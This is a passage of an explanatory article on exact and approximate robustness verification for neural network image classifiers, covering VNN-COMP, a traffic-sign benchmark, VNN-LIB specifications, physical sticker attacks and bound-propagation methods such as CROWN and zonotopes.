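# Approximate and exact verification of robustness in neural network image classifiers

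## What a robustness proof claims and what a counterexample is

Neural network verification is a field of computer science concerned with proving mathematical statements about a trained network's outputs. For image classifiers, the usual statement is local robustness, which means that no small change to a given image alters the label the network assigns to it. A program called a verifier takes the network, the image and a limit on the change, and tries either to prove the statement or to find a counterexample, which is an altered image within the limit that gets a different label. Testing alone cannot prove robustness, because even a small image has too many slight variants to try them all. Exact methods can in principle always determine whether the statement is true, while approximate methods are faster but often end without an answer.

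### The classifier, the allowed changes and the margin

An image classifier is a function f. Its input x is a list of pixel values, its output is a list of scores, one for each class, and its label is the class with the highest score. The computation runs through layers. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, an early exact verifier, write layer k as

Vₖ = ReLU(Wₖ Vₖ₋₁ + Bₖ)

where Vₖ₋₁ holds the values from the layer before, and training sets the weights Wₖ and the biases Bₖ. The function ReLU(z) = max(0, z) leaves a positive number unchanged (the node is then "active") and replaces a negative one with zero ("inactive"). Everything else in the layer is linear, so the difficulty of verification comes from the ReLU nodes.

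A toy classifier with a single pixel is small enough to check by hand. Let the pixel x run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let the network have two ReLU nodes, a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(x − 0.2). Class A gets the score a and class B gets b + 0.1. At x₀ = 0.5, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.4, so the label is A.

The allowed changes form a ball around the original image x₀:

B(x₀, ε) = {x : ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε}

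The maximum norm ‖·‖∞ measures the distance between two images as the largest change in any pixel value. Each pixel value can therefore change by up to the perturbation radius ε, independently of the others, so the set of allowed images, called a ball, has the shape of a box. Typical radii are small. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) compared eight exact verifiers on 79 networks, mainly at ε = 0.012, which is about three of the 255 steps between black and white.

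Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, defines local robustness by the label: the class with the highest score must be the same class t for every x in the ball. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, express it through one number, the margin:

h(x) = min over j ≠ t of (fₜ(x) − fⱼ(x))

The function h(x) is the score of the correct class t minus the highest score of any other class. The network is locally robust at x₀ if h(x) > 0 for every x in B(x₀, ε). A counterexample is an x in B(x₀, ε) with h(x) ≤ 0, so a tie counts as a violation.

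In the toy classifier, the margin is a − b − 0.1. It is 0.1 for every pixel value x above 0.2, falls as x decreases below 0.2, and reaches zero at x = 0.1. The classifier is therefore robust at x₀ = 0.5 for every radius below 0.4, and at ε = 0.4 the pixel value 0.1 is a counterexample.

A proof of this kind covers one image and one radius. It does not extend to other images, or to fog or a rotated camera, which usually change some pixels by more than ε. The network must also classify the original image correctly, because a misclassified image is already a counterexample. König notes that the 2022 benchmarks of VNN-COMP, the field's yearly competition, excluded such images.

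### Soundness, completeness and the four verdicts

A verifier is sound if it never declares a property proved when a counterexample exists. It is complete, or exact, if it always ends with either a proof or a counterexample, given enough time and memory. König states this last condition explicitly, and it matters a good deal in practice. An incomplete verifier may fail to give an answer however long it is allowed to run, but it is typically still sound.

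A user wants to know whether the label stays the same for every allowed input, and a verifier answers this by checking whether a counterexample exists. A specification file describes what would count as a counterexample, and the standard language for these files is VNN-LIB. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a query as satisfiable if some input makes all its conditions true, and as unsatisfiable otherwise. For robustness, the conditions are that every pixel lies within ε of its original value and that some wrong class scores at least as high as the correct one. A result of SAT (satisfiable) therefore means that the network violates the property, and UNSAT (unsatisfiable) means that the property holds.

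| Verdict | What happened | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| UNSAT (proved robust) | The tool showed that no input fits the description of a counterexample | The label holds throughout the ball, if the tool is sound |
| SAT (violated) | The tool found an input that fits | The network is not robust here; running it on that input checks the result |
| Unknown | The tool stopped with neither a proof nor a counterexample | Nothing about the network |
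| Timeout | The time limit ended the run | Nothing about the network; more time might bring an answer |

Anyone who has the network can check a SAT result by running the network on the counterexample, but most tools report UNSAT without evidence that an outsider could check. Even if a verification method is sound, its code may have bugs. To look for them, Zhou and colleagues trained 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples that the usual searches miss. The test exposed bugs in three established verifiers: α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

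Another gap arises because many verifiers treat the network as a function on the real numbers, as Roy and colleagues point out, while the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic and rounds at every step. An UNSAT result from such a verifier is a theorem about the idealised network, and rounding can in principle make it false for the deployed one. In version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, anyone writing a query must explicitly permit this idealisation by declaring the variables as "real".

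VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, has compared verifiers every year since 2020, on problems that range from aircraft collision avoidance to traffic-sign recognition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is a proof or a counterexample. An incorrect answer loses 150, and a timeout, an error or "unknown" scores zero, so guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is right more than about 94% of the time. The organisers generally do not know the true answer beforehand, so when tools disagree, a reported violation counts as correct only if its counterexample passes a check, which the organisers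 tightened in 2026.

This rule penalizes a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. Zhou and colleagues describe a case from 2023 in which Marabou reported proofs for a whole benchmark of vision transformers (a type of image network) on which no participant had found a violation. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

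### Three things that go by the name "approximate"

Writers use "approximate" for methods that differ in what they can establish. In verification proper, an approximate method computes outer bounds on the network's outputs. It replaces the network with a relaxation, a simpler set of constraints that allows every behaviour of the network and some that the network cannot produce. If the margin is always positive in the relaxation, it is also positive in the network, and the property is proved. Otherwise, the property may or may not hold.

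In the toy classifier with ε = 0.1, the pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so a is at least 0.4 and b is at most 0.4. A verifier that bounds the two nodes separately can conclude only that the margin is at least 0.4 − 0.4 − 0.1 = −0.1, although the true margin is 0.1 for every pixel value in this range. The combination a = 0.4 and b = 0.4 is a spurious counterexample, because the first requires a pixel value of 0.4 and the second requires 0.6. Outer bounds can therefore prove robustness but cannot refute it on their own.

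An attack searches the ball for a counterexample by testing actual images, usually following the gradient of the margin downhill. Any counterexample it finds is real once the network's output confirms it, but failing to find one does not prove robustness. At ε = 0.45, the toy classifier has a counterexample at x = 0.05, but the margin is flat around x₀ = 0.5, so a gradient search that starts there has no slope to follow.

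A tool can blur this distinction by reporting a verdict based on a search. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, estimates the range of each output from sampled and optimised points, and reports "unsat" if no violation is possible within those ranges. The estimated ranges may be too narrow, and the tool's own description in the competition report calls such results "high-confidence but unsound".

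Many verifiers combine an attack with outer bounds. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline, uses only these two methods. It runs an attack first, then tries to prove the property with outer bounds, and returns "unknown" if both fail. Ladner and colleagues report that in the main track of the 2026 competition, it returned 1,007 SAT verdicts against 1,182 for the winner, α,β-CROWN, but only 544 UNSAT verdicts against 1,982. Part of the difference arises because the organisers count SuperSimple as a participant in 17 benchmarks and α,β-CROWN in 24. Still, the results suggest that on these benchmarks simple methods come much closer to the state of the art in finding violations than in proving robustness.

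NNV and n2v, two tools from Vanderbilt University, include a mode that gives statistical guarantees. It uses conformal prediction, which runs the network on sampled inputs to derive a region that will contain the output for a newly drawn input with a stated probability. The NNV team reports that this scales better to large networks and images, but a counterexample can exist even when the guarantee holds. In the toy classifier at ε = 0.45, about 94% of the allowed pixel values keep the label A, but the classifier is not robust because the rest change the label. In a real image, with thousands of pixels, the share of counterexamples can be so small that random sampling would almost never find one.

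### Why exact answers can take so long

Exact verifiers settle every question, but their running time limits their use. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear conditions on inputs and outputs is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

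The proof translates a well-known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three true-or-false conditions to hold. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU node handles a clause:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

The result is 1 if any of the three conditions holds and 0 if none does. The results for n clauses add up to n exactly when an assignment satisfies the whole formula, so a verifier that determines whether the sum can reach n is solving 3-SAT. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) found flaws in how the original proof handled inputs that are not exactly 0 or 1, and in the argument that the problem belongs to NP. It repaired both, so the theorem stands, and showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. VNN-COMP uses a construction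 of this type to test verifiers, with 100 networks that encode formulas whose answers the benchmark's designer knew in advance.

Finding a counterexample is a problem of this kind. Proving robustness is the complementary problem, and Wurm places it in co-NP for ReLU networks and the maximum norm. Problems in co-NP have short certificates for their "no" answers. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that verification is also co-NP-hard, even for one hidden layer, one output and a single threshold on that output.

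The repaired proof by Sälzer and Lange also shows which part of verification is slow. Once someone specifies which ReLU nodes are active, the remaining question is a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time, that is, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. But n nodes allow up to 2ⁿ such specifications. The toy classifier has at most four. The aircraft networks on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex have 300 ReLU nodes each, which allows up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex nevertheless proved several properties of these networks, because for many of the nodes it never had to consider the active and inactive cases separately.

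In practice, verifiers trade speed against completeness. An exact verifier must resort to branch and bound, which splits the question into cases and bounds each one, and the number of cases grows exponentially in the worst case. An incomplete verifier instead uses a relaxation that takes polynomial time but gives up completeness (*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, 2026). No exact method can be fast on every network unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, but the question was still open in late November 2026, according to Basu and Sabin's *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (2026).

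NP-completeness concerns the worst case, but the hard cases don't all depend on special weight values that a little noise would destroy. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that, even after small random changes to every weight, no sound and complete verifier has a polynomial expected running time for every starting network, under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. The theorem leaves open how hard typical trained networks are to verify, so evidence about those has to come from experiments. In one that Ladner and colleagues describe, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers trained for provable robustness. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them, or 5%, with rates for individual networks ranging from 1.3% to 14.3%.

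## Writing the robustness question for a traffic-sign classifier

Before a verifier can run, someone has to choose the network, the images, the kind of change, the radius and the condition on the output. These choices determine what an UNSAT or SAT verdict means. The traffic-sign benchmark of VNN-COMP is a useful example because its designers, Andreea Postovan and Mădălina Erașcu of the West University of Timișoara, documented each choice. They released the benchmark in May 2023, and Ladner and colleagues describe the same networks and specifications in their report on the 2026 competition.

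### The networks

To recognise a traffic sign, software first finds it in the camera image and draws a box around it, and a classifier then assigns the contents of the box to a class of sign. The benchmark covers only the classifier.

Postovan and Erașcu (2023), in *Architecturing Binarized Neural Networks for Traffic Sign Recognition*, wanted to build classifiers that were accurate, small enough for the limited computers in cars, and easier to verify than conventional ones. They used binarised networks, whose weights and activations are mostly limited to −1 and +1. A binary weight takes one bit instead of 32, so their most accurate network needs 226 KiB of memory instead of 6,932 KiB. These networks replace ReLU with the sign function, which outputs −1 for a negative number and +1 otherwise. The first layer still receives ordinary pixel values because converting the image itself to −1 and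 +1 drastically lowered accuracy.

Accuracy and ease of verification were hard to combine. A network with two binarised convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights over the image, classified 81.54% of the German test images correctly but had about a million parameters. Adding max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, cut the number of parameters to about 52,000 but reduced accuracy to 1.42%, which is worse than random guessing among 43 classes. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values between layers, raised accuracy to 39.55%. Deeper networks with larger input images reached 96.45%. On the same dataset, the best conventional network that Postovan and Erașcu cite scores 99.46%, and people score 98.84%.

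For the benchmark, which they present in *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023), they selected three networks:

| Input image | Input variables | Parameters | Accuracy, German signs | Accuracy, Belgian signs | Accuracy, Chinese signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 pixels | 12,288 | 1,775,264 | 96.45% | 88.17% | 81.50% |
| 48 × 48 pixels | 6,912 | 905,120 | 95.28% | 87.78% | 83.90% |
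| 30 × 30 pixels | 2,700 | 1,005,584 | 81.54% | not reported | not reported |

All three networks were trained only on German signs. The Belgian figures cover the 23 classes that the Belgian dataset shares with the German one, and the Chinese figures cover the 15 that the Chinese dataset shares with it. Every parameter in the 30-pixel network is binary, while the other two networks have a few real-valued parameters (2,368 and 832) because of batch normalisation.

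Some benchmarks in the 2023 competition had more parameters than the traffic-sign benchmark, and some had larger inputs. Postovan and Erașcu argue that theirs is harder because it combines many parameters and large inputs with 43 classes and weight matrices that contain no zeros. In discussions before the competition, they learned that no tool from the previous year could handle these networks.

### The images and the radii

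The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, the dataset for all three networks, has 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images. They range from 25 × 25 to 243 × 225 pixels, so software has to resize each one before the network can process it. The robustness question concerns the resized image. When a 243 × 225 photograph shrinks to 30 × 30, each new pixel represents about 60 original ones, and many different changes to the photograph can produce the same small change in that pixel.

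For each network, Postovan and Erașcu picked three test images at random and wrote five questions about each, with ε = 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, for a total of 45 questions. The number is small because the competition's rules limit a tool to six hours per benchmark, which allows 480 seconds per question. Postovan and Erașcu (2023) mention in the slides for a talk on the benchmark that the competition used different images from those submitted in advance, to prevent teams from tuning their tools to particular images.

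Postovan and Erașcu don't mention excluding images that the network already misclassifies. If they excluded none, the accuracies in the table imply a chance of about 58% that the network misclassifies at least one of the nine images. Whether the network can count as robust on such an image depends on the definition. In *When to Trust AI*, a survey of certification methods, Kwiatkowska and Zhang count a misclassified image as a counterexample at any radius. Postovan and Erașcu only require the network to give every image in the ball the same label as the original, so a network that gives them all the same wrong label is robust by their definition.

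Pixel values in this benchmark run from 0 to 255, so the five radii range from 0.4% to 5.9% of the scale. Other image benchmarks in the 2026 competition mostly use radii at the lower end of this range. Ladner and colleagues list 1/255 for the vision transformers and for TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, and either 2/255 or 8/255 for classifiers of small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The two largest traffic-sign radii exceed all of these.

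Postovan and Erașcu give no physical reason for their five values, such as a measurement of how much dusk or dirt changes a pixel. Testing several radii still helps locate the point where the network stops being robust. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call this the maximal safe radius, the largest ε for which the label holds throughout the ball. If a verifier proves robustness at ε = 3 and finds a counterexample at ε = 5, the maximal safe radius of that image lies between 3 and 5. The answer can change only once as ε grows, because each ball contains all the smaller ones. A counterexample at ε = 3 is therefore also a counterexample at 5, 10 and 15.

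### One specification file, line by line

A verifier receives the question as two files. One contains the network in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format that most machine-learning software can produce. The other contains the property, written in the VNN-LIB language. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues proposed VNN-LIB in *Standardization of Neural Networks Verification* (2023) because, without a common standard, researchers had trouble sharing benchmarks, reproducing results and using a tool outside the field it came from.

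Postovan and Erașcu explain the format using image 1678 of the German dataset and the 30-pixel network. The file first declares 2,700 input variables, X_0 to X_2699, one for each of the three colour values at each of the 900 pixels. It then declares 43 output variables, Y_0 to Y_42, one for each class's score.

Next come the ranges. The last pixel value of this image is 24, so with ε = 10 it may lie anywhere between 14 and 34:

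```
(assert (>= X_2699 14.00000000))
(assert (<= X_2699 34.00000000))
```

Each of the other inputs has a similar pair of lines, which makes 5,400 conditions in total. With ε = 1, the range for this pixel value would be 23 to 25. A reader can recover the original image and ε from these conditions, although neither is written in them. Each original value is the midpoint of its range, and ε is half the range's width.

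The last condition concerns the output. The label in question is class 38, and the file describes a violation:

Y₀ ≥ Y₃₈ or Y₁ ≥ Y₃₈ or … or Y₄₂ ≥ Y₃₈

The list has 42 alternatives, one for each class other than 38. Together they are equivalent to h(x) ≤ 0, where h is the margin. They must be joined by "or" because a single rival class is enough to change the label. If they were joined by "and", a counterexample would need all 42 other classes to score at least as high as class 38 on the same image. A verifier could then prove that no counterexample exists, even for a network that is easy to fool.

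### Ties, fractional pixels and impossible colours

A file of this kind allows some counterexamples that an engineer might not regard as errors. A proof of robustness is still valid, because it rules out these counterexamples too, but a SAT verdict may not indicate an error the engineer would recognize.

Ties, like the toy classifier's counterexample at ε = 0.4, are one source of such cases. Whether the label changes depends on how the software breaks ties. If it picks the lower-numbered class, a tie with class 12 changes the label but a tie with class 40 does not.

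Exact ties are rare in most networks, where the scores are real numbers, but they matter in practice in a binarised network. Postovan and Erașcu describe the output of the last layer as a list of whole numbers. In the 30-pixel network, this layer adds up 23,328 terms for each class (32 filters at 27 × 27 positions), and each term is −1 or +1. Every score is therefore an even number between −23,328 and 23,328, so the margin between two scores changes in steps of two and can easily reach exactly zero. Replacing ≥ with > would exclude the ties, but then a proof would no longer guarantee the label, since a tie could still change it.

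A verifier may also return a counterexample with fractional pixel values. An ordinary image file stores whole numbers, so at ε = 1 a pixel value of 24 can only stay the same or change to 23 or 25. The ball around image 1678 still contains about 10¹²⁸⁸ whole-number images. The specification, however, allows every real number in the range, such as 24.37. Rounding a fractional counterexample gives an image that a file can store, but the network may classify that image correctly. Fractional inputs can also arise in practice. Resizing often computes weighted averages of neighbouring pixels, and unless the software rounds the results, the network receives fractions.

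The ends of the scale raise a similar problem. A pixel value of 5 with ε = 10 has the range −5 to 15, although no image contains a negative value. Many specifications therefore clip the ranges to the valid scale, here 0 to 255. Postovan and Erașcu do not mention clipping, and the definition they use to generate the ranges sets no limit at either end. Their worked example does not show whether they clip, because its bounds, 14 and 34, are inside the scale. Users of the benchmark can check by searching its files for lower bounds below 0 or upper bounds above 255. If there are any, a counterexample may depend on colours that cannot occur, and it needs the same scrutiny as one with fractional values.

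### Brightness, contrast and occlusion

Letting every pixel change independently plausibly models camera sensor noise, but when the sun goes behind a cloud, all pixels darken together. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) compared these two kinds of change on a prototype network from Airbus in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*. The network has about 8,000 ReLU nodes and sorts greyscale 32 × 32 images, taken from a taxiing aircraft, into four classes: aircraft, vehicle, person, and no object. The team examined only the 1,145 of 1,342 test images that the network classified correctly.

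They defined noise as the usual ball of radius ε, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. For an original image x₀, the other two kinds of change are

- brightness: x = x₀ + b, with |b| ≤ β
- contrast: x = μ + c(x₀ − μ), with |c − 1| ≤ γ

A brightness change adds the same number b to every pixel. A contrast change multiplies each pixel's distance from a fixed mean μ by the same factor c. In both cases a single number determines the altered image, whereas noise involves 1,024 independent numbers.

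Most verifiers accept only ranges for individual inputs, so Elboher and colleagues added a layer in front of the network. For brightness, the layer takes the original pixels and b as inputs and adds b to each pixel. The verifier can then be given a range for b and fixed values for the pixels. Letting the pixels vary by ε as well combines brightness with noise. For contrast, the layer's only input is c, and the image's pixel values become weights, so each image needs a separate network. Contrast can't be combined with noise this way, because the verifier would have to multiply two unknowns, c and the pixel value, and most methods handle only linear operations.

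The team wanted answers for 30 combinations of ε and β and for nine values of γ on each image, with up to 22,500 seconds per query. To save time, they used the fact that a counterexample (SAT) remains one when the limits grow, and a proof of robustness (UNSAT) remains valid when they shrink. On a grid of ε and β, the SAT and UNSAT answers therefore form two regions separated by a staircase-shaped border, and an algorithm that follows the border can infer the answers elsewhere. It ran the verifier Marabou on 13,231 noise and brightness queries and deduced the remaining 59% of the answers. For the contrast queries, a binary search over γ needed 3,915 runs and avoided the other 62%.

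The same idea applies to the traffic-sign benchmark. A binary search over five nested radii needs at most three verifier runs, so 27 runs could answer all 45 questions if none times out.

Elboher and colleagues conclude that the classifier is much more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. Part of this result follows from the definitions. The noise ball of radius 0.1 contains every brightness change of up to 0.1, so a network that is robust to the noise must also be robust to the brightness change. Similarly, with the team's value of μ = 0.2585, a contrast factor within γ of 1 changes no pixel by more than about 0.74γ. At comparable limits, the classifier could not have been less vulnerable to noise, so only the size of the gap is an empirical finding. The gap is still useful to know because a proof for brightness may succeed at limits where the noise ball contains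 a counterexample. The team finds the result somewhat reassuring, since operators can reduce sensor noise by technical means but cannot control the weather or the time of day.

Occlusion, where an object covers part of the sign, requires another set of images. A specification can describe a covered patch of 5 × 5 pixels in a 30 × 30 image by letting the patch's 75 colour values range from 0 to 255 and fixing the other 2,625. The patch fits into the image at 676 positions, and each position requires its own question or its own branch of a larger question. A pixel ball with ε = 15 includes hardly any of these images, and the occlusion set does not include images with slight changes everywhere, so proving robustness on one set does not prove it on the other.

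Guo and colleagues tested OccRob (2023), their verifier for occlusion, on German traffic signs, which makes it the work most similar to this benchmark. According to Postovan and Erașcu, however, the tests used only parts of the dataset and small networks of 70 to 1,300 ReLU nodes with no convolutional layers, and the paper did not report the networks' accuracies. It is therefore unclear how well the results would carry over to classifiers accurate enough to use.

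Very small occlusions can also matter. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard image of a red traffic light that a network classifies as green after a single pixel turns green. This is the smallest possible change by number of altered pixels, but it is large in the maximum norm, so a ball of small radius in that norm would exclude it.

### Changes of viewpoint

A car sees a sign from many distances and angles, and even a slight camera movement can change pixels at the sign's edges by much more than 15. One VNN-COMP benchmark, MetaRoom, covers camera motion for indoor robots that recognise 20 kinds of objects. In its specification, each pixel ranges from the lowest to the highest value it takes in images computed from many camera positions around a starting point.

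This turns a change of viewpoint into a box that any verifier can process. The camera moves along or turns around one axis, so the true images lie along a single curve, but the box also contains every other combination of pixel values within the ranges. A counterexample may therefore show a scene that no camera position produces. The box also grows quickly as the camera moves. Ladner and colleagues give typical limits of 0.00001 metres for a shift and 0.00025 degrees for a rotation, while an approaching car covers a million times that shift in less than a second.

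None of these sets includes differences in sign design between countries, so a proof about a ball around a German image does not show how well a network will classify foreign signs. The most accurate of the three traffic-sign networks loses 8 percentage points of accuracy on Belgian signs and 15 on Chinese ones, even though these signs belong to classes it has learned.

### Stickers on real signs

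Deliberate tampering is the most studied physical threat to sign recognition. A printed sticker on a sign, for example, changes the pixels it covers by far more than any radius in the benchmark and leaves the rest unchanged. Researchers have designed such stickers for years, mostly to attack academic models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested them on commercially available cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which appeared at a security conference in February 2025.

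The team borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024, each from one of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They reproduced three published methods for making a sign undetectable with stickers and applied them to stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. Since manufacturers keep their neural networks secret, the team optimised each sticker against one of two public ones, in the hope that it would also work on the cars. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, which gives five pairs of car and sign. With three methods and two public networks, there were 30 combinations. The team tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph across the top of a parking garage on sunny afternoons.

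In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car recognised the sign every time. In the other two, both involving the stop-sign function of the same car, the attack succeeded in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original publications reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to models that the attacker had not seen.

These figures do not show that the cars are robust, since an attacker with access to the manufacturer's neural network might do much better. The tests also covered only one speed and one kind of weather. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate seems generous because it counts all the cars sold by five brands, while the team tested only one model from each of four brands.

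The more important finding for anyone writing a specification is that the failures probably occurred because some cars store a sign and its position until they have passed it. The team showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work the whole time the car could detect the sign, whereas a fake sign has to fool the car only once. Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates of earlier hiding attacks on this basis. Some that had reached about 50% to 90% by the usual measures dropped to 6.6% or less, even though the attacker knew the network.

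The traffic-sign benchmark cannot represent an attack of this kind. Its classifiers take an image that contains only the sign, and none of their 43 classes stands for "no sign", so they have no output for a hidden sign. Each of its questions also concerns a single image, while the behaviour of these cars depends on a sequence of images. A counterexample for one image may be harmless if the car recognises the sign a moment earlier or later. But if the error makes the car detect a sign that is not there, one image can be enough to affect its behaviour, because the car keeps the detected sign in memory.

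## Approximate verification: bounding the outputs

Approximate verifiers prove robustness by showing that a lower bound on the margin is positive. Methods for computing this bound differ mainly in how much information they keep about the dependencies between values in the network, and keeping more usually takes more time.

A network with two inputs and two ReLU nodes is enough to compare them. Each input lies between −1 and 1, and

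z₁ = x₁ + x₂,  z₂ = x₁ − x₂

h₁ = ReLU(z₁),  h₂ = ReLU(z₂)

margin = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂

The sum h₁ + h₂ equals 2x₁ when both nodes are active, and x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂ when only one is. Each of these is at most 2, so the true minimum of the margin is 0.5 and the network is robust.

### Interval bounds

The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, computes a lowest and a highest possible value for every node, layer by layer. If the inputs of a linear layer z = Wx + b have midpoints c and can deviate from them by up to r, then

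midpoint of z = Wc + b

maximum deviation of z = |W| r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU node whose input ranges from l to u has an output between max(0, l) and max(0, u).

In the example, z₁ and z₂ each range from −2 to 2, so h₁ and h₂ each range from 0 to 2. The margin is therefore at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. Because this lower bound is negative, the verdict is "unknown".

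The calculation takes about as long as running the network twice, but it treats the nodes as independent. Node h₁ reaches 2 only at the input (1, 1) and node h₂ only at (1, −1), so they cannot both be 2. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) note in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that interval bounds are the only relaxation they study that is inexact even on linear layers. For example, the sum z₁ + z₂ equals 2x₁ and never exceeds 2, but the separate ranges of z₁ and z₂ allow it to reach 4. In a deep network these errors build up, because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide.

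### The triangle relaxation

A linear relaxation keeps the equations of the linear layers and replaces only the ReLU function. If a node's input range lies entirely on one side of zero, the node is stable and needs no approximation: its output is always z or always 0. A node is unstable if l < 0 < u. For an unstable node, the relaxation allows any output h that satisfies three inequalities:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

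In a plot of h against z, the constraints enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The true outputs lie along its two lower edges. The error is largest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle allows values up to −lu/(u − l).

Both nodes in the example have l = −2 and u = 2, so the third inequality becomes h ≤ z/2 + 1. It follows that

margin ≥ 2.5 − (z₁/2 + 1) − (z₂/2 + 1) = 0.5 − x₁ ≥ −0.5

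This is a full unit better than the interval bound because x₂ cancels out, but the verdict is still "unknown".

In larger networks, a linear program finds the minimum. Finding l and u for every node takes the most computation, since the tightest values require two more linear programs per node. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports that experiments with this method on small image classifiers took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

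The traffic-sign networks use the sign function instead of ReLU, which makes relaxation harder. For an unstable sign node with output s, the tightest set of linear constraints is

−1 ≤ s ≤ 1,  s ≤ 1 − 2z/l,  s ≥ −1 + 2z/u

Just below z = 0 the true output is −1, but these constraints allow almost +1. The error can therefore be close to 2 for any range that includes zero, however narrow. The triangle of a ReLU node, by contrast, shrinks with its range. If interval bounds leave 1% of the 23,328 terms in each class score of the 30-pixel network undetermined, every score has a range of about 467 points.

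### CROWN and α-CROWN

CROWN avoids the linear programs by bounding each unstable node with only two straight lines. The upper line is the same as in the triangle. The lower line is h = αz, where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1.

The method works backwards from the output. It starts with the margin, written as a weighted sum of the values in the last hidden layer, and replaces each of them with a line: the lower line if its weight is positive and the upper line if its weight is negative. The result is a lower bound that is linear in z. Substituting z = Wx + b expresses this bound in terms of the layer before, and the procedure repeats until only the inputs remain. The bound then has the form a·x + d, and its minimum over a ball of radius ε around x₀ is

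a·x₀ + d − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …)

For the two-neuron network, this is the same calculation as above and gives −0.5. The lower lines are not used because h₁ and h₂ both have negative weights.

A backward pass from the output needs the bounds l and u for every node, and CROWN computes them with similar passes that start at each hidden layer. The amount of computation therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of layers, but all the steps are matrix operations, which run well on a graphics processor.

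The choice of α matters when a node has a positive weight. Changing one sign in the example gives the margin 2.5 + h₁ − h₂, whose true minimum is again 0.5, at the input (1, −1). CROWN's bound is now

1.5 + (α − 0.5)x₁ + (α + 0.5)x₂

With α = 1 its minimum is −0.5, so the verdict is "unknown". With α = 0.5 it is 0.5, which is exact and proves robustness. CROWN fixes each slope by a simple rule, normally choosing 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines. α-CROWN instead adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to improve the bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the optimiser can stop at any point and the result is still sound, but each step repeats the backward pass. According to the α,β-CROWN team's description in the report by Ladner and colleagues, their tool optimises the bounds of the hidden layers and the output together. In the original example,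 where both weights are negative, α-CROWN cannot improve on −0.5.

How many properties these bounds can prove depends on the network. SuperSimple, the baseline in the 2026 competition, uses CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting the problem into cases. On a malware-classification benchmark it proved 120 properties, one fewer than the winner, α,β-CROWN. It proved 54 on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks and none on TinyImageNet, while α,β-CROWN proved 139 on each. The TinyImageNet result understates what the bounds can prove, because the benchmark's designers had removed the properties that plain CROWN could prove and SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

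### Zonotopes and star sets

CROWN carries a formula backwards from the output, whereas zonotopes and star sets carry a description of all possible values forwards from the input. A zonotope consists of a midpoint plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. Two nodes that depend on the same input share that number, so linear layers lose nothing. At an unstable ReLU node, the zonotope needs an upper and a lower line with the same slope, λ = u/(u − l):

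h = λz − (λl/2)(1 + e),  −1 ≤ e ≤ 1

The new number e represents the uncertainty that the node adds. In the example, λ is 0.5 and the margin becomes

1.5 − x₁ − 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂

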